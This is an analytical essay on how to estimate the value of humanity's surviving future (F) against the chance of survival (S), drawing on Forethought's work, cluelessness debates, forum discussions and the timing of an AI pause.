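In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the evidence plausibly supports a distribution of future value with no defined mean, such as the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are common enough that the average of a growing sample never converges. F would then be undefined, even though the 99.99th percentile would still exist. The argument applies to moral views that add up value without limit, so it doesn't affect views that cap total value.

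### Whether any number is justified

Some arguments in *No Easy Eutopia* and its companion essays support a higher F and others a lower one, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can weigh them against each other. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes two sources of ignorance about an action's consequences. She calls the first simple cluelessness. For example, stopping to let a pedestrian cross the road might change which children are later born, and one of them might become a tyrant or a great doctor, but nobody has reason to expect the tyrant more than the doctor. Greaves thinks people can reasonably treat these two possibilities as cancelling out.

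In cases of complex cluelessness, people have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A world government might stop destructive competition, but it might also lock in its founders' mistakes. These effects are not symmetrical, so symmetry gives no reason to treat them as equal. One could guess the size of each effect, calculate the balance and act on it. Greaves allows that this may ultimately be the right response, but she suspects the problem is more fundamental.

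Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares Greaves's title, that our understanding of consequences is always too coarse to justify preferring one action to another for the good of everyone. To justify that preference, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideal version of herself, able to add up every consequence across the cosmos, would rank the action higher. DiGiovanni thinks we lack such a reason because many possible consequences have never occurred to anyone, and the categories people do use, such as "misaligned AIs take over", cover outcomes of very different value. He adds that people trying to improve the long-run future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good plan look bad.

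He objects to precise numbers because they are arbitrary, which is worse than being hard to choose. If nothing favours 6 percent over 2 or 15 percent, a person who writes down 6 percent has added something that her evidence doesn't contain. He would use an interval instead, and he doesn't think it contains a true number that more thought would reveal.

In the two-world example, if the evidence supports any credence in the hopeful world from 1 to 30 percent, F could be anything from 0.7 to 18 percent. A policy that would raise F by 0.02 in the hopeful world and lower it by 0.002 in the other is worth doing if the credence in the hopeful world is above about 9 percent. Someone with a precise credence of 10 percent would favour the policy by a tiny margin. DiGiovanni would say that this person has no impartial reason to favour or oppose it, because the answer depends on an arbitrary choice within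 the interval. Raising the benefit from 0.02 to 0.021 would not help, since the threshold would still lie well inside the interval.

DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters, since people can still be honest and compassionate. He suggests that those who think they can ignore the consequences they are clueless about should perhaps favour causes with near-term benefits. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops formal rules for setting such consequences aside. If someone followed such rules and was clueless about the distant future, F might have no bearing on their decision.

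A commenter on a forum post about superintelligent AI made a blunter objection. Someone there had said, with about 90 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent of randomly produced superintelligent systems would be conscious. The commenter called this fan fiction, because nobody has observed a superintelligent system or can measure consciousness, yet 90 percent confidence implies that the speaker could make ten such predictions and expect to be wrong only once. The commenter added that dividing the possibilities into categories does not help, because anyone can do that with any subject. When another reader replied that the number only described a subjective belief, the commenter answered that other people would still base their own beliefs on it. Much the same objection applies to F, which depends partly on how many future minds will be conscious.

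A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* was about as pessimistic as MacAskill about the value of a surviving future but was reluctant to give a number, "being very unsure how to quantify it". That pessimism, without a numerical estimate, was enough for the participant to argue for pausing AI development soon, partly to gain time to improve that future.

### Acting on a best guess

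Defenders of numbers reply that people who decline to state one will act on one anyway. Suppose a donor thinks S is 0.8. She can pay for a project that raises S by 1 percentage point or one that raises F by 0.2 points. The first adds 0.01 × F to the product S × F, and the second adds 0.002 × S. If she chooses the second because she thinks it does more good, she must believe that

F < 0.2 × S = 0.16

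Her choice reveals an upper limit on F, and a series of such choices could narrow the range further. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose does not give her an impartial reason for her choice. She may simply like the people who run the second project. This is a fair reply to the claim that every decision implies a precise number. But if she says she is choosing based on consequences, others can fairly ask which values of F would change her mind.

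Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, offers a way to keep precise numbers while admitting how fragile they are. A credence is fragile if a little more thought or evidence could easily change it a lot. Someone who says 6 percent after a minute's thought should expect to revise that number much more than someone who says 6 percent after years of study. Lewis thinks many questions about the deep future are extremely hard to investigate but "not totally intractable". If so, a fragile estimate is a reason to investigate what could change it most.

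Another reply is that the sceptics' arguments apply too widely. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum post, noted that similar arguments would leave people clueless about their own self-interest. Ngo, in an objection DiGiovanni lists, points out that people also overlook possible consequences in everyday decisions, and presumably are not clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that everyday choices, unlike choices about the whole future, usually come out the same however one fills in the gaps. This distinction is sensible, but it means that the size of the gaps has to be settled case by case. In the example above, a policy that raised F by 0.02 in both worlds would be better at every point in the interval.

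Estimates of F have also changed in response to arguments, as MacAskill's did between 2022 and 2025. This is some evidence that they reflect more than mood, though one respondent to Bensinger's survey wrote that a change of mood could shift an answer by tens of percentage points. Bad arguments can also change people's estimates, so it would be stronger evidence if people who started far apart read the same essays and ended up closer together. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

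The sceptics have a strong case against treating 5 to 10 percent as a measurement, but their case against using numbers at all is weaker because even a wide interval excludes some claims. For example, no reasonable interval would make common-sense utopia a tenth as valuable as the best feasible future on a linear view.

### How to report an estimate

An estimate such as "F is 6 percent" is of little use unless the estimator at least says what counts as survival, which moral view she is using, and what she thinks the best feasible future looks like. One reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* objected that people's ideas of near-optimal flourishing probably differ greatly. If so, several people could answer "6 percent" while picturing incompatible futures.

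Splitting the estimate into scenarios shows where people disagree. In this invented example, Clara and David agree on each scenario's value but assign the scenarios different probabilities.

| Scenario, given survival | Clara | David | Value on a linear view | Value with a low ceiling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most people with power converge on good values | 10% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| A minority converges and trades with the rest | 40% | 28% | 0.02 | 0.85 |
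| Competition decides most of what happens | 30% | 40% | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| An early lock-in fixes unexamined values | 20% | 30% | 0.002 | 0.3 |

On the linear view, Clara's F is 6.0 percent and David's is 1.8 percent. With a low ceiling, the figures are 65 percent and 55 percent. Almost all of the disagreement on the linear view comes from the top row. If David raised his 2 percent in that row to 10 percent and scaled back the other rows in proportion, his F would be 5.8 percent. Clara and David could then argue about moral convergence instead of F, and historians and psychologists might be able to help with that question.

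Ranges are more informative if they come with a reason. Clara might say that after a year of study she could see herself putting the top row anywhere from 3 to 20 percent, which would put her F between 2.6 and 11 percent. Sandberg and colleagues use a stricter test that would also work well for F. For each factor, they ask how many orders of magnitude the range must span for it to be bold to claim a narrower one. Forethought's values for F, from 1 to 50 percent, span less than two orders of magnitude.

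Estimators can also tie F to questions that will have answers within their lifetimes. Clara might say that her F would be 9 percent if a large country gave digital minds legal protection by 2040 and 5 percent if none did. If she thinks the chance of such protection is 25 percent, the weighted average is the 6 percent she started with. In 2040, she would have to revise her estimate as promised or explain why not. The outcome would test her 25 percent, though not F itself, and would make it harder for her to treat whatever happened as confirmation. DiGiovanni suggests a related exercise of comparing forecasting methods in fields where researchers often discover important new considerations, to see which methods hold up best.

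Respondents should come from different circles. Moorhouse worries that Forethought's researchers share assumptions that outsiders find hard to identify and that may influence their work unexamined. He thinks the best critics understand the group but are far enough outside it to see alternatives. A useful panel would include people like Anthis, who doubts that the average future is good, and people who hold easygoing moral views. They should write down their answers before seeing anyone else's, since they could easily drift towards the published 5 to 10 percent. Bensinger had the same concern about his respondents, some of whom might have read a forum discussion in which he gave his own views.

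If enough people published numbers for each scenario, others could combine them as Sandberg and colleagues did with estimates for the Drake equation. They repeatedly picked a published estimate of each factor at random and multiplied them together. About 64 percent of the published totals exceeded 100 civilizations in the galaxy, but the recombined estimates implied roughly a 30 percent chance that humanity is alone in it, because a few researchers had given very low numbers for single factors. The same procedure could show whether the scenario numbers from a group of people who each report an F of around 6 percent together support a much lower or higher F.

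## What the estimates imply for priorities

Forethought argues that improving the future and making sure there is one deserve roughly comparable priority. This claim is weaker than what someone who accepts that F is 5 to 10 percent might conclude, which is that people should work on the first instead of the second. Forethought starts with a simple calculation of how much value is at stake in each, but turning that into advice takes several more guesses.

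### How much value is at stake

Forethought compares the value gained by cutting the shortfall in F by 1 percent, 0.01 × S × (1 − F), with the value gained by cutting the shortfall in S by 1 percent, 0.01 × F × (1 − S). Dividing the first gain by the second gives its ratio, which we can also write as

[S ÷ (1 − S)] ÷ [F ÷ (1 − F)]

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this ratio is the odds of S divided by the odds of F. F is an average, not a probability, but the arithmetic is the same. If S is 0.8, its odds are 4 to 1, and if F is 0.1, its odds are 1 to 9. The ratio is then 4 × 9 = 36, so cutting the shortfall of F by 1 percent does 36 times as much good as cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1 percent.

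| S | F | Gain from cutting 1 − S by 1% | Gain from cutting 1 − F by 1% | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0027 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0035 | 0.0015 | 0.4 |

Forethought gives a range of 1.9 to 9,801 for the ratio and settles on about 100. The pairs behind that range are in the first, second and fourth rows. Forethought's table lists the gains for an S of 0.99 as 0.0001 and 0.9801. Both are a hundred times too large, so their ratio is still correct.

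The ratio is 1 when S equals F, and survival has more at stake when S is lower than F. If F is only 0.1, S can be lower only if the risk of catastrophe is very high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 percent. These people chose to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what others believe. But even if S is only 0.3, the ratio is 3.9 when F is 0.1, and survival would have more at stake only if F exceeded 0.3.

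More moderate pessimism about S still lowers the ratio. One reader of MacAskill's series objected that he relied on old estimates of the risk of catastrophe, including ones from 2020 and 2022. If that risk is 50 percent rather than 20, the ratio falls from 36 to 9.

Another reader argued that surviving this century is not enough, because a civilization that never achieves lasting safety will eventually die out. MacAskill replied that this later risk affects both kinds of work equally, so it doesn't change how they compare. If people can reduce that later risk today, he expects the work to look more like improving F, for example by making human decisions wiser.

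### Other ways to count progress

The figure of 36 depends on treating a 1 percent cut in either shortfall as the same amount of progress. Forethought prefers this measure, but also compares a gain of one percentage point in S with the same gain in F. The ratio is then S ÷ F, or 8 in the same example. Percentage points are an odd unit for comparing effort, because when S is 0.99, gaining one more means eliminating all the remaining risk.

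Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which Moorhouse wrote using a model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato, starts from what a unit of effort does. It treats F as the chance of a mostly-great future, given survival, and assumes that each unit of effort shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same amount. A small shift of size a then changes a probability p by

a × p × (1 − p)

so effort achieves most when p is near one half and very little when p is near 0 or 1. If people have equal control over the odds of S and the odds of F, work on F adds S × aF(1 − F) and work on S adds F × aS(1 − S). The ratio is

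(1 − F) ÷ (1 − S)

With an S of 0.8 and an F of 0.1, the ratio is 4.5. Work on F still has the advantage, but the advantage is one-eighth as large as on Forethought's preferred measure, because a low F now also counts as evidence that the problem is hard.

Moorhouse's main point is that an uncertain outcome may not be one we can influence. If a bill has an even chance of passing a city council because the members are undecided, a good campaign could tip the vote. But perhaps the members will all follow the mayor, who has already decided, and the chance is even only because you don't know her decision. Then a campaign probably makes no difference.

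Uncertainty about the chance of a mostly-great future may reduce the expected effect of trying to raise that chance. Suppose a unit of effort raises the chance, p, in proportion to p(1 − p). If someone is certain that the chance is 10 percent, the expected effect is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If she instead has 10 percent credence that the chance is 91 percent and 90 percent credence that it is 1 percent, the average is still 10 percent, but the expected effect falls to 0.017 on the same scale, less than a fifth as much.

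Under Moorhouse's best guess about this distribution, uncertainty reduces the expected effect of work on F by about 60 percent. The reduction for S is smaller because people know more about survival. Nuclear near misses, for instance, are evidence that it was never guaranteed. Together, these reductions roughly double the value of work on survival relative to work on F, which would reduce the 4.5 to a little over 2. Moorhouse considers a factor of two "small change" when people are this uncertain, and warns that S and F may be too abstract to support firm conclusions.

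The definition of survival can change the ratio by far more than a factor of two. Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, and that 19 of the 20 percentage points of risk come from AI takeovers that would leave a worthless future. If we count those takeovers as survival, S rises to 0.99 and F falls to about 0.081. The ratio rises from 36 to about 1,100, even though the likelihood and value of every possible future stay the same.

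This problem affected a week-long poll on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. During Existential Choices Debate Week, users rated how much they agreed that an extra unit of effort would do more good by making extinction less likely than by improving the futures in which we survive. A footnote defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life from Earth, including AI. One participant pointed out that, under this definition, AI could kill every human without causing extinction, and he or she ignored the footnote when voting. Another accepted the definition and voted against extinction work because he thought work on AI risk was mostly about improving the future. Two people who wanted to fund the same AI safety project could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

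### What an averted catastrophe is worth

Multiplying S by F assumes that a world saved from catastrophe would do as well as any other surviving world. Forethought doubts this, because a world that nearly destroys itself is probably badly run in other ways too. In its example of well-run and badly-run worlds, a rescued world has an average F of 1.9 percent, about a fifth of the overall F of 10 percent. Cutting the shortfall in F by 1 percent in every surviving world would then gain about 185 times as much value as preventing 1 percent of catastrophes wherever they occur, compared with 36 times if rescued worlds did as well as the others.

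Forethought also gives an argument that favors preventing takeover. If the best possible algorithms are far more efficient than today's, AI may become dangerous faster, and each computer could eventually support more value. In that case, people who prevent a takeover are likely to be in a world where more is at stake. Forethought finds this argument weaker, mainly because it is unsure how strong the links are, but calls the matter debatable. The simple example also leaves out that a survival project can make a world better run, such as by teaching rival governments to cooperate.

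Forethought's correction for aliens, which lowers F, makes the gap larger. On its assumptions, the ratio rises to

36 ÷ (1 − A/2)

where A is the share of our potential resources that aliens would have used in our absence. The ratio is 48 if A is one half and 72 if A is 1.

If a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, another species could evolve high intelligence and build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years remaining. Forethought thinks this is more likely than not. Suppose 5 of the 20 percentage points of risk come from such pandemics, a successor has a 60 percent chance of appearing, and its civilization would do as well as ours. Then 3 of those 5 points no longer count as lost, so S rises to 0.83 and the ratio rises from 36 to 44. This reasoning does little to reduce the expected loss from an AI takeover, since the AI could prevent any successor from emerging.

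### Neglected, but perhaps for good reason

Working on an enormous problem can be a poor use of time if many people already work on it or if the work doesn't help. Forethought guesses that F is 10 to 100 times more neglected than S, counting both money and skilled labour.

Forethought expects spending on survival to rise as the dangers become clearer, because most people do not want to die. The US government values an American life at about $10 million when it decides how much to spend on safety. At that value, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Forethought does not expect them to spend that much, but it sees no comparable demand for using distant galaxies well, or for ensuring that a misaligned AI would build something worthwhile after killing everyone.

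However, the same indifference makes F harder to improve. People already want to avoid a pandemic, so a campaigner only has to warn them of the danger, but a campaign for the welfare of digital minds has to make them care about something new. People who profit from those minds may also oppose giving them rights. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules on AI rights or space usage usually require governments to agree.

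Some questions about F will also arise only after AI has changed a great deal. Work done on them now may turn out to be irrelevant, and far more capable AI systems may be able to do it later. Forethought thinks this often justifies discounting the value of such work heavily, though the work can still be worth doing after a 90 percent discount.

Forethought's main worry is that this work will not produce results in time. The fields of AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop, and Forethought thinks that starting work in the most neglected areas looks better if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do almost any intellectual work that people do) is at least three years away. For someone who starts in October 2026, that means late 2029 or after. If they give that a 40 percent chance and expect their work to be useless otherwise, they should multiply its value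 by 0.4. A 100-fold advantage over work on survival would then fall to 40-fold, provided short timelines did not also make survival work less valuable. At a 1 percent chance, the advantage would disappear.

Several participants in the debate week doubted that people can predict how to improve the distant future. One thought extinction was almost the only outcome whose effects would reliably last. Another noted that visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago look bad today, whereas preventing extinction is good according to most moral views. These are good objections to campaigning for a particular set of values, but much weaker objections to keeping options open, which leaves later generations free to correct today's mistakes.

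Forethought gives some reasons for optimism about tractability. Suppose doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10 percent of it. If a problem were a tenth as tractable, each doubling would solve only 1 percent, so solving 10 percent would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. If it were ten times as tractable, a single doubling would solve almost all of it, and large, neglected problems that easy to solve must be rare. Forethought infers that problems that seem tractable at all usually differ in tractability by less than a factor of about 100.

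Forethought's case for working on F relies heavily on the history of work on AI takeover. A decade ago, few jobs or charities were devoted to that risk, and MacAskill and Trammell doubted that such work could achieve much. They now think they were wrong. Early researchers worked on simpler versions of the problem, and Forethought suggests doing the same for F. Rules about asteroid mining could set precedents for dividing up other star systems, and decisions about the values of current AI systems could inform the choice of values for much more powerful ones. But the history of AI takeover work may be unrepresentative, because speculative fields that failed are easier to forget.

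Forethought guesses that F is 10 to 100 times less tractable than S, which would roughly cancel F's greater neglectedness. If the two cancel exactly, F is about 100 times as good a focus as S because its scale is about 100 times as large. Forethought claims only that F is "at least in the same ballpark", which seems wise. If F is 10 times as neglected as S but 100 times less tractable, it is only 10 times as good a focus. If the scale ratio is also 1.9 instead of 100, S is about five times as good a focus as F.

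Forethought therefore recommends a mixture of work to improve F and work on existential risk, and expects personal fit to decide most careers. It thinks many people would do best to save money or gain skills until there are more opportunities to improve F, while others will be better suited to the established work on existential risk.

### If even a tenfold improvement leaves almost nothing

A commenter on Moorhouse and MacAskill's 2025 forum summary accepted that value might be a product of many factors but rejected their conclusion about what to work on. If society gets dozens of factors wrong, fixing one might make the future ten times as good but only raise its value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum, which is still almost nothing.

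The commenter thought people should focus on worlds where success is within reach, because better reasoning, bargaining and wealth would lead society to get things right systematically. Suppose the fragile world and the promising world are equally likely, and the promising one will be worth 0.5 unless something disrupts it. A tenfold improvement in the fragile world would add about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the expected value. Reducing the chance of disruption in the promising world by one in a million would add 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, over 500 times as much.

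MacAskill replied that the point holds for a hundred factors but not necessarily for five. If four factors score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.1, the product is 0.066, and increasing the fifth to 0.9 raises the product to 0.59. Someone could therefore aim to help in worlds where society gets all but one factor right, or try to improve all the factors at once.

He agreed with the commenter about worlds that are promising because people come to share good values. But a mostly-great future might instead be easy to reach because value has a low upper limit. In that case, the comparison is between moral views, and measuring value from 0 to 1 on every view would assume that the views have equal stakes.

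The objection is convincing against minor improvements to a future that is bound to be nearly worthless, but it gives less support to survival work in particular. The commenter's example of a disruption was a permanent dictatorship with bizarre aims. Preventing it would raise S if the dictatorship would have made the future worthless, but F if it would have left a future worth 0.02.

### Seeking power for oneself

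If nobody else will ever share a person's values, she might conclude that she should gather as much power as possible. Forethought answers this argument with a comparison.

Suppose people never converge, she holds a billionth of all power, and the future is on course for one hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she held all the power. Over her career, she might increase her power a hundredfold. The future would then reach one millionth of that value, a gain of about 10⁻⁶.

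If people, aliens and AI systems broadly converge under good conditions, with an S of 0.8 and an F of 0.1, a person would have to raise S by 1 in 100,000, or F by a little over 1 in a million, to gain 10⁻⁶. Forethought thinks someone who devotes her life to the problem can do better than that.

The gains are not far apart, so the argument depends on what one career can achieve. If each career raised S by 1 in 100,000, 20,000 careers would eliminate a 20 percent risk. That assumption is optimistic but not absurd. If she gives convergence only a 1 percent chance, her work must do about 99 times as much good if convergence happens as seeking power would do if it doesn't. But the hundredfold increase in power is also optimistic, since everyone else who reasoned this way would be competing for the same power.

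Many people think humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. If they are right, there is a special reason to keep humans in control. Forethought finds this intermediate position less plausible, because it considers shared human preferences too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. It thinks people would converge only if something about the world itself caused them to, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and this could cause other minds to converge too.

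### When survival is unlikely

A very high risk of catastrophe does not by itself rule out working on F. If S is 1 percent, it can increase at most 100-fold. If F is also one in ten thousand, it can increase up to 10,000-fold, and the odds ratio is about 101. Making surviving futures more than 100 times as good would therefore do more than eliminating every risk.

One critic accepts this arithmetic but thinks people should still focus on survival when catastrophe is likely, because current trends and assumptions would be poor guides to the worlds that survive. In those worlds, attacks on data centres might have stopped AI development, someone might have used AI to stage a coup, or civilization might have collapsed and most knowledge been lost.

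Whether a policy helps or harms could also depend on why humanity survived. Shifting power from AI companies to governments would probably improve the future if humanity survived because governments were unexpectedly wise, but it might make things worse if humanity survived because a reckless government started a nuclear war that halted AI. The event that saved humanity might also erase earlier work. For example, a carefully negotiated law would be lost if existing governments collapsed.

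The critic also gives the odder reason that learning humanity had survived could change someone's moral beliefs. She might think that survival is more likely if machines cannot match human intelligence, and that if they can't, humans are probably special in other ways too. Learning of humanity's survival would then lower her credence that animals matter as much as people, from 59 to 34 percent in the critic's example. So she would have to decide what counts as a better future using moral beliefs she does not yet hold.

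The critic allows that survival could depend on a single lucky accident that left everything else unchanged, in which case ordinary plans would still work. Forethought advises people to act as if the factor they aren't working on will turn out well. Someone working on F should plan for the worlds that survive, since her work has no effect in the rest, and someone working on S should care most about saving worlds that are likely to flourish. This advice helps people choose which worlds to plan for, but it doesn't make strange worlds easier to predict.

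### Pausing AI now or later

During the debate week, *jackva's quick takes* questioned whether work on survival can be compared with work on the value of the future, because few projects predictably affect only one. A pause in AI development, for example, could give people time both to make AI safer and to work out what a good future requires.

In 2026, a participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why MacAskill wanted a pause only once AI had reached human level. People can influence the future throughout the transition to advanced AI, and they permanently lose some chances to do so if they wait. During a pause, they could study how to make AI systems better at philosophy. They could also persuade companies to consider building systems that are unsure about morality and motivated to do good, and they could look for ways to make such systems safe.

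The person who replied thought a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help with these problems, and preferred an international pause in two years to one now. If only one pause is possible, a tenfold advantage would justify waiting unless waiting made a pause less than a tenth as likely. This person called these views very tentative and worried that arguing over the date could make any pause less likely.

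The participant asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause might make a later one easier by setting a precedent and creating the institutions to enforce it. The person who replied feared that an early pause would make a later one harder if people saw nothing useful come of it, and thought that a pause shortly after the release of GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing.

They also disagreed about how much AI would help. The participant expected AI to improve more slowly at philosophy and long-term strategy than at mathematics or programming, because nobody can quickly check answers in those first two fields. AI could also hold philosophy back by producing bad arguments that people find convincing. The replier expected philosophy to speed up more than experimental science, since it needs only thinking, but agreed that this would not happen if AI could not do philosophy properly.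 If the participant is right, a pause two years later would come when AI could change the world quickly but could not yet help people decide which changes to make.

### Steady improvement or a distant ideal

Another participant in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but questioned aiming for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching such a future to sailing to a small island. The participant instead compared society to a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and wanted to improve the ship so that it reliably moved towards better ones. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most voyages to miss the island, steady improvement would at least do some good along the way.

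Moorhouse agrees that the island analogy is misleading in some respects, because life aboard the ship matters too, futures may not divide neatly into successes and failures, and the route may affect the value of the result. He does not think people should do whatever makes a great future most likely, which might mean handing all power to one group and hoping it chooses well. He treats making great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for raising expected value. He also allows that an action might be wrong even if it has the highest expected value.

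The two approaches can conflict. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly raise the value of the future from 0.05 to 0.06, where 1 is the value of the best feasible future. An ambitious plan might achieve that best future, but would otherwise leave a future worth 0.03. The ambitious plan has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above about 3 percent. Enthusiasts for grand plans often overestimate that chance, so they could choose the worse plan.

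Moorhouse hopes such conflicts are rare in practice. For instance, preventing a small group from seizing power seems good on both approaches. In reply, the participant recommended *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, in which the philosopher Gerald Gaus describes a choice societies may face when the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal.

The theory of value also affects this dispute. If value has a low ceiling, steady improvement could bring society close to the best future without anyone aiming at it. If value increases linearly with resources, a better-run society would also have to make better use of the rest of the reachable universe to get close.
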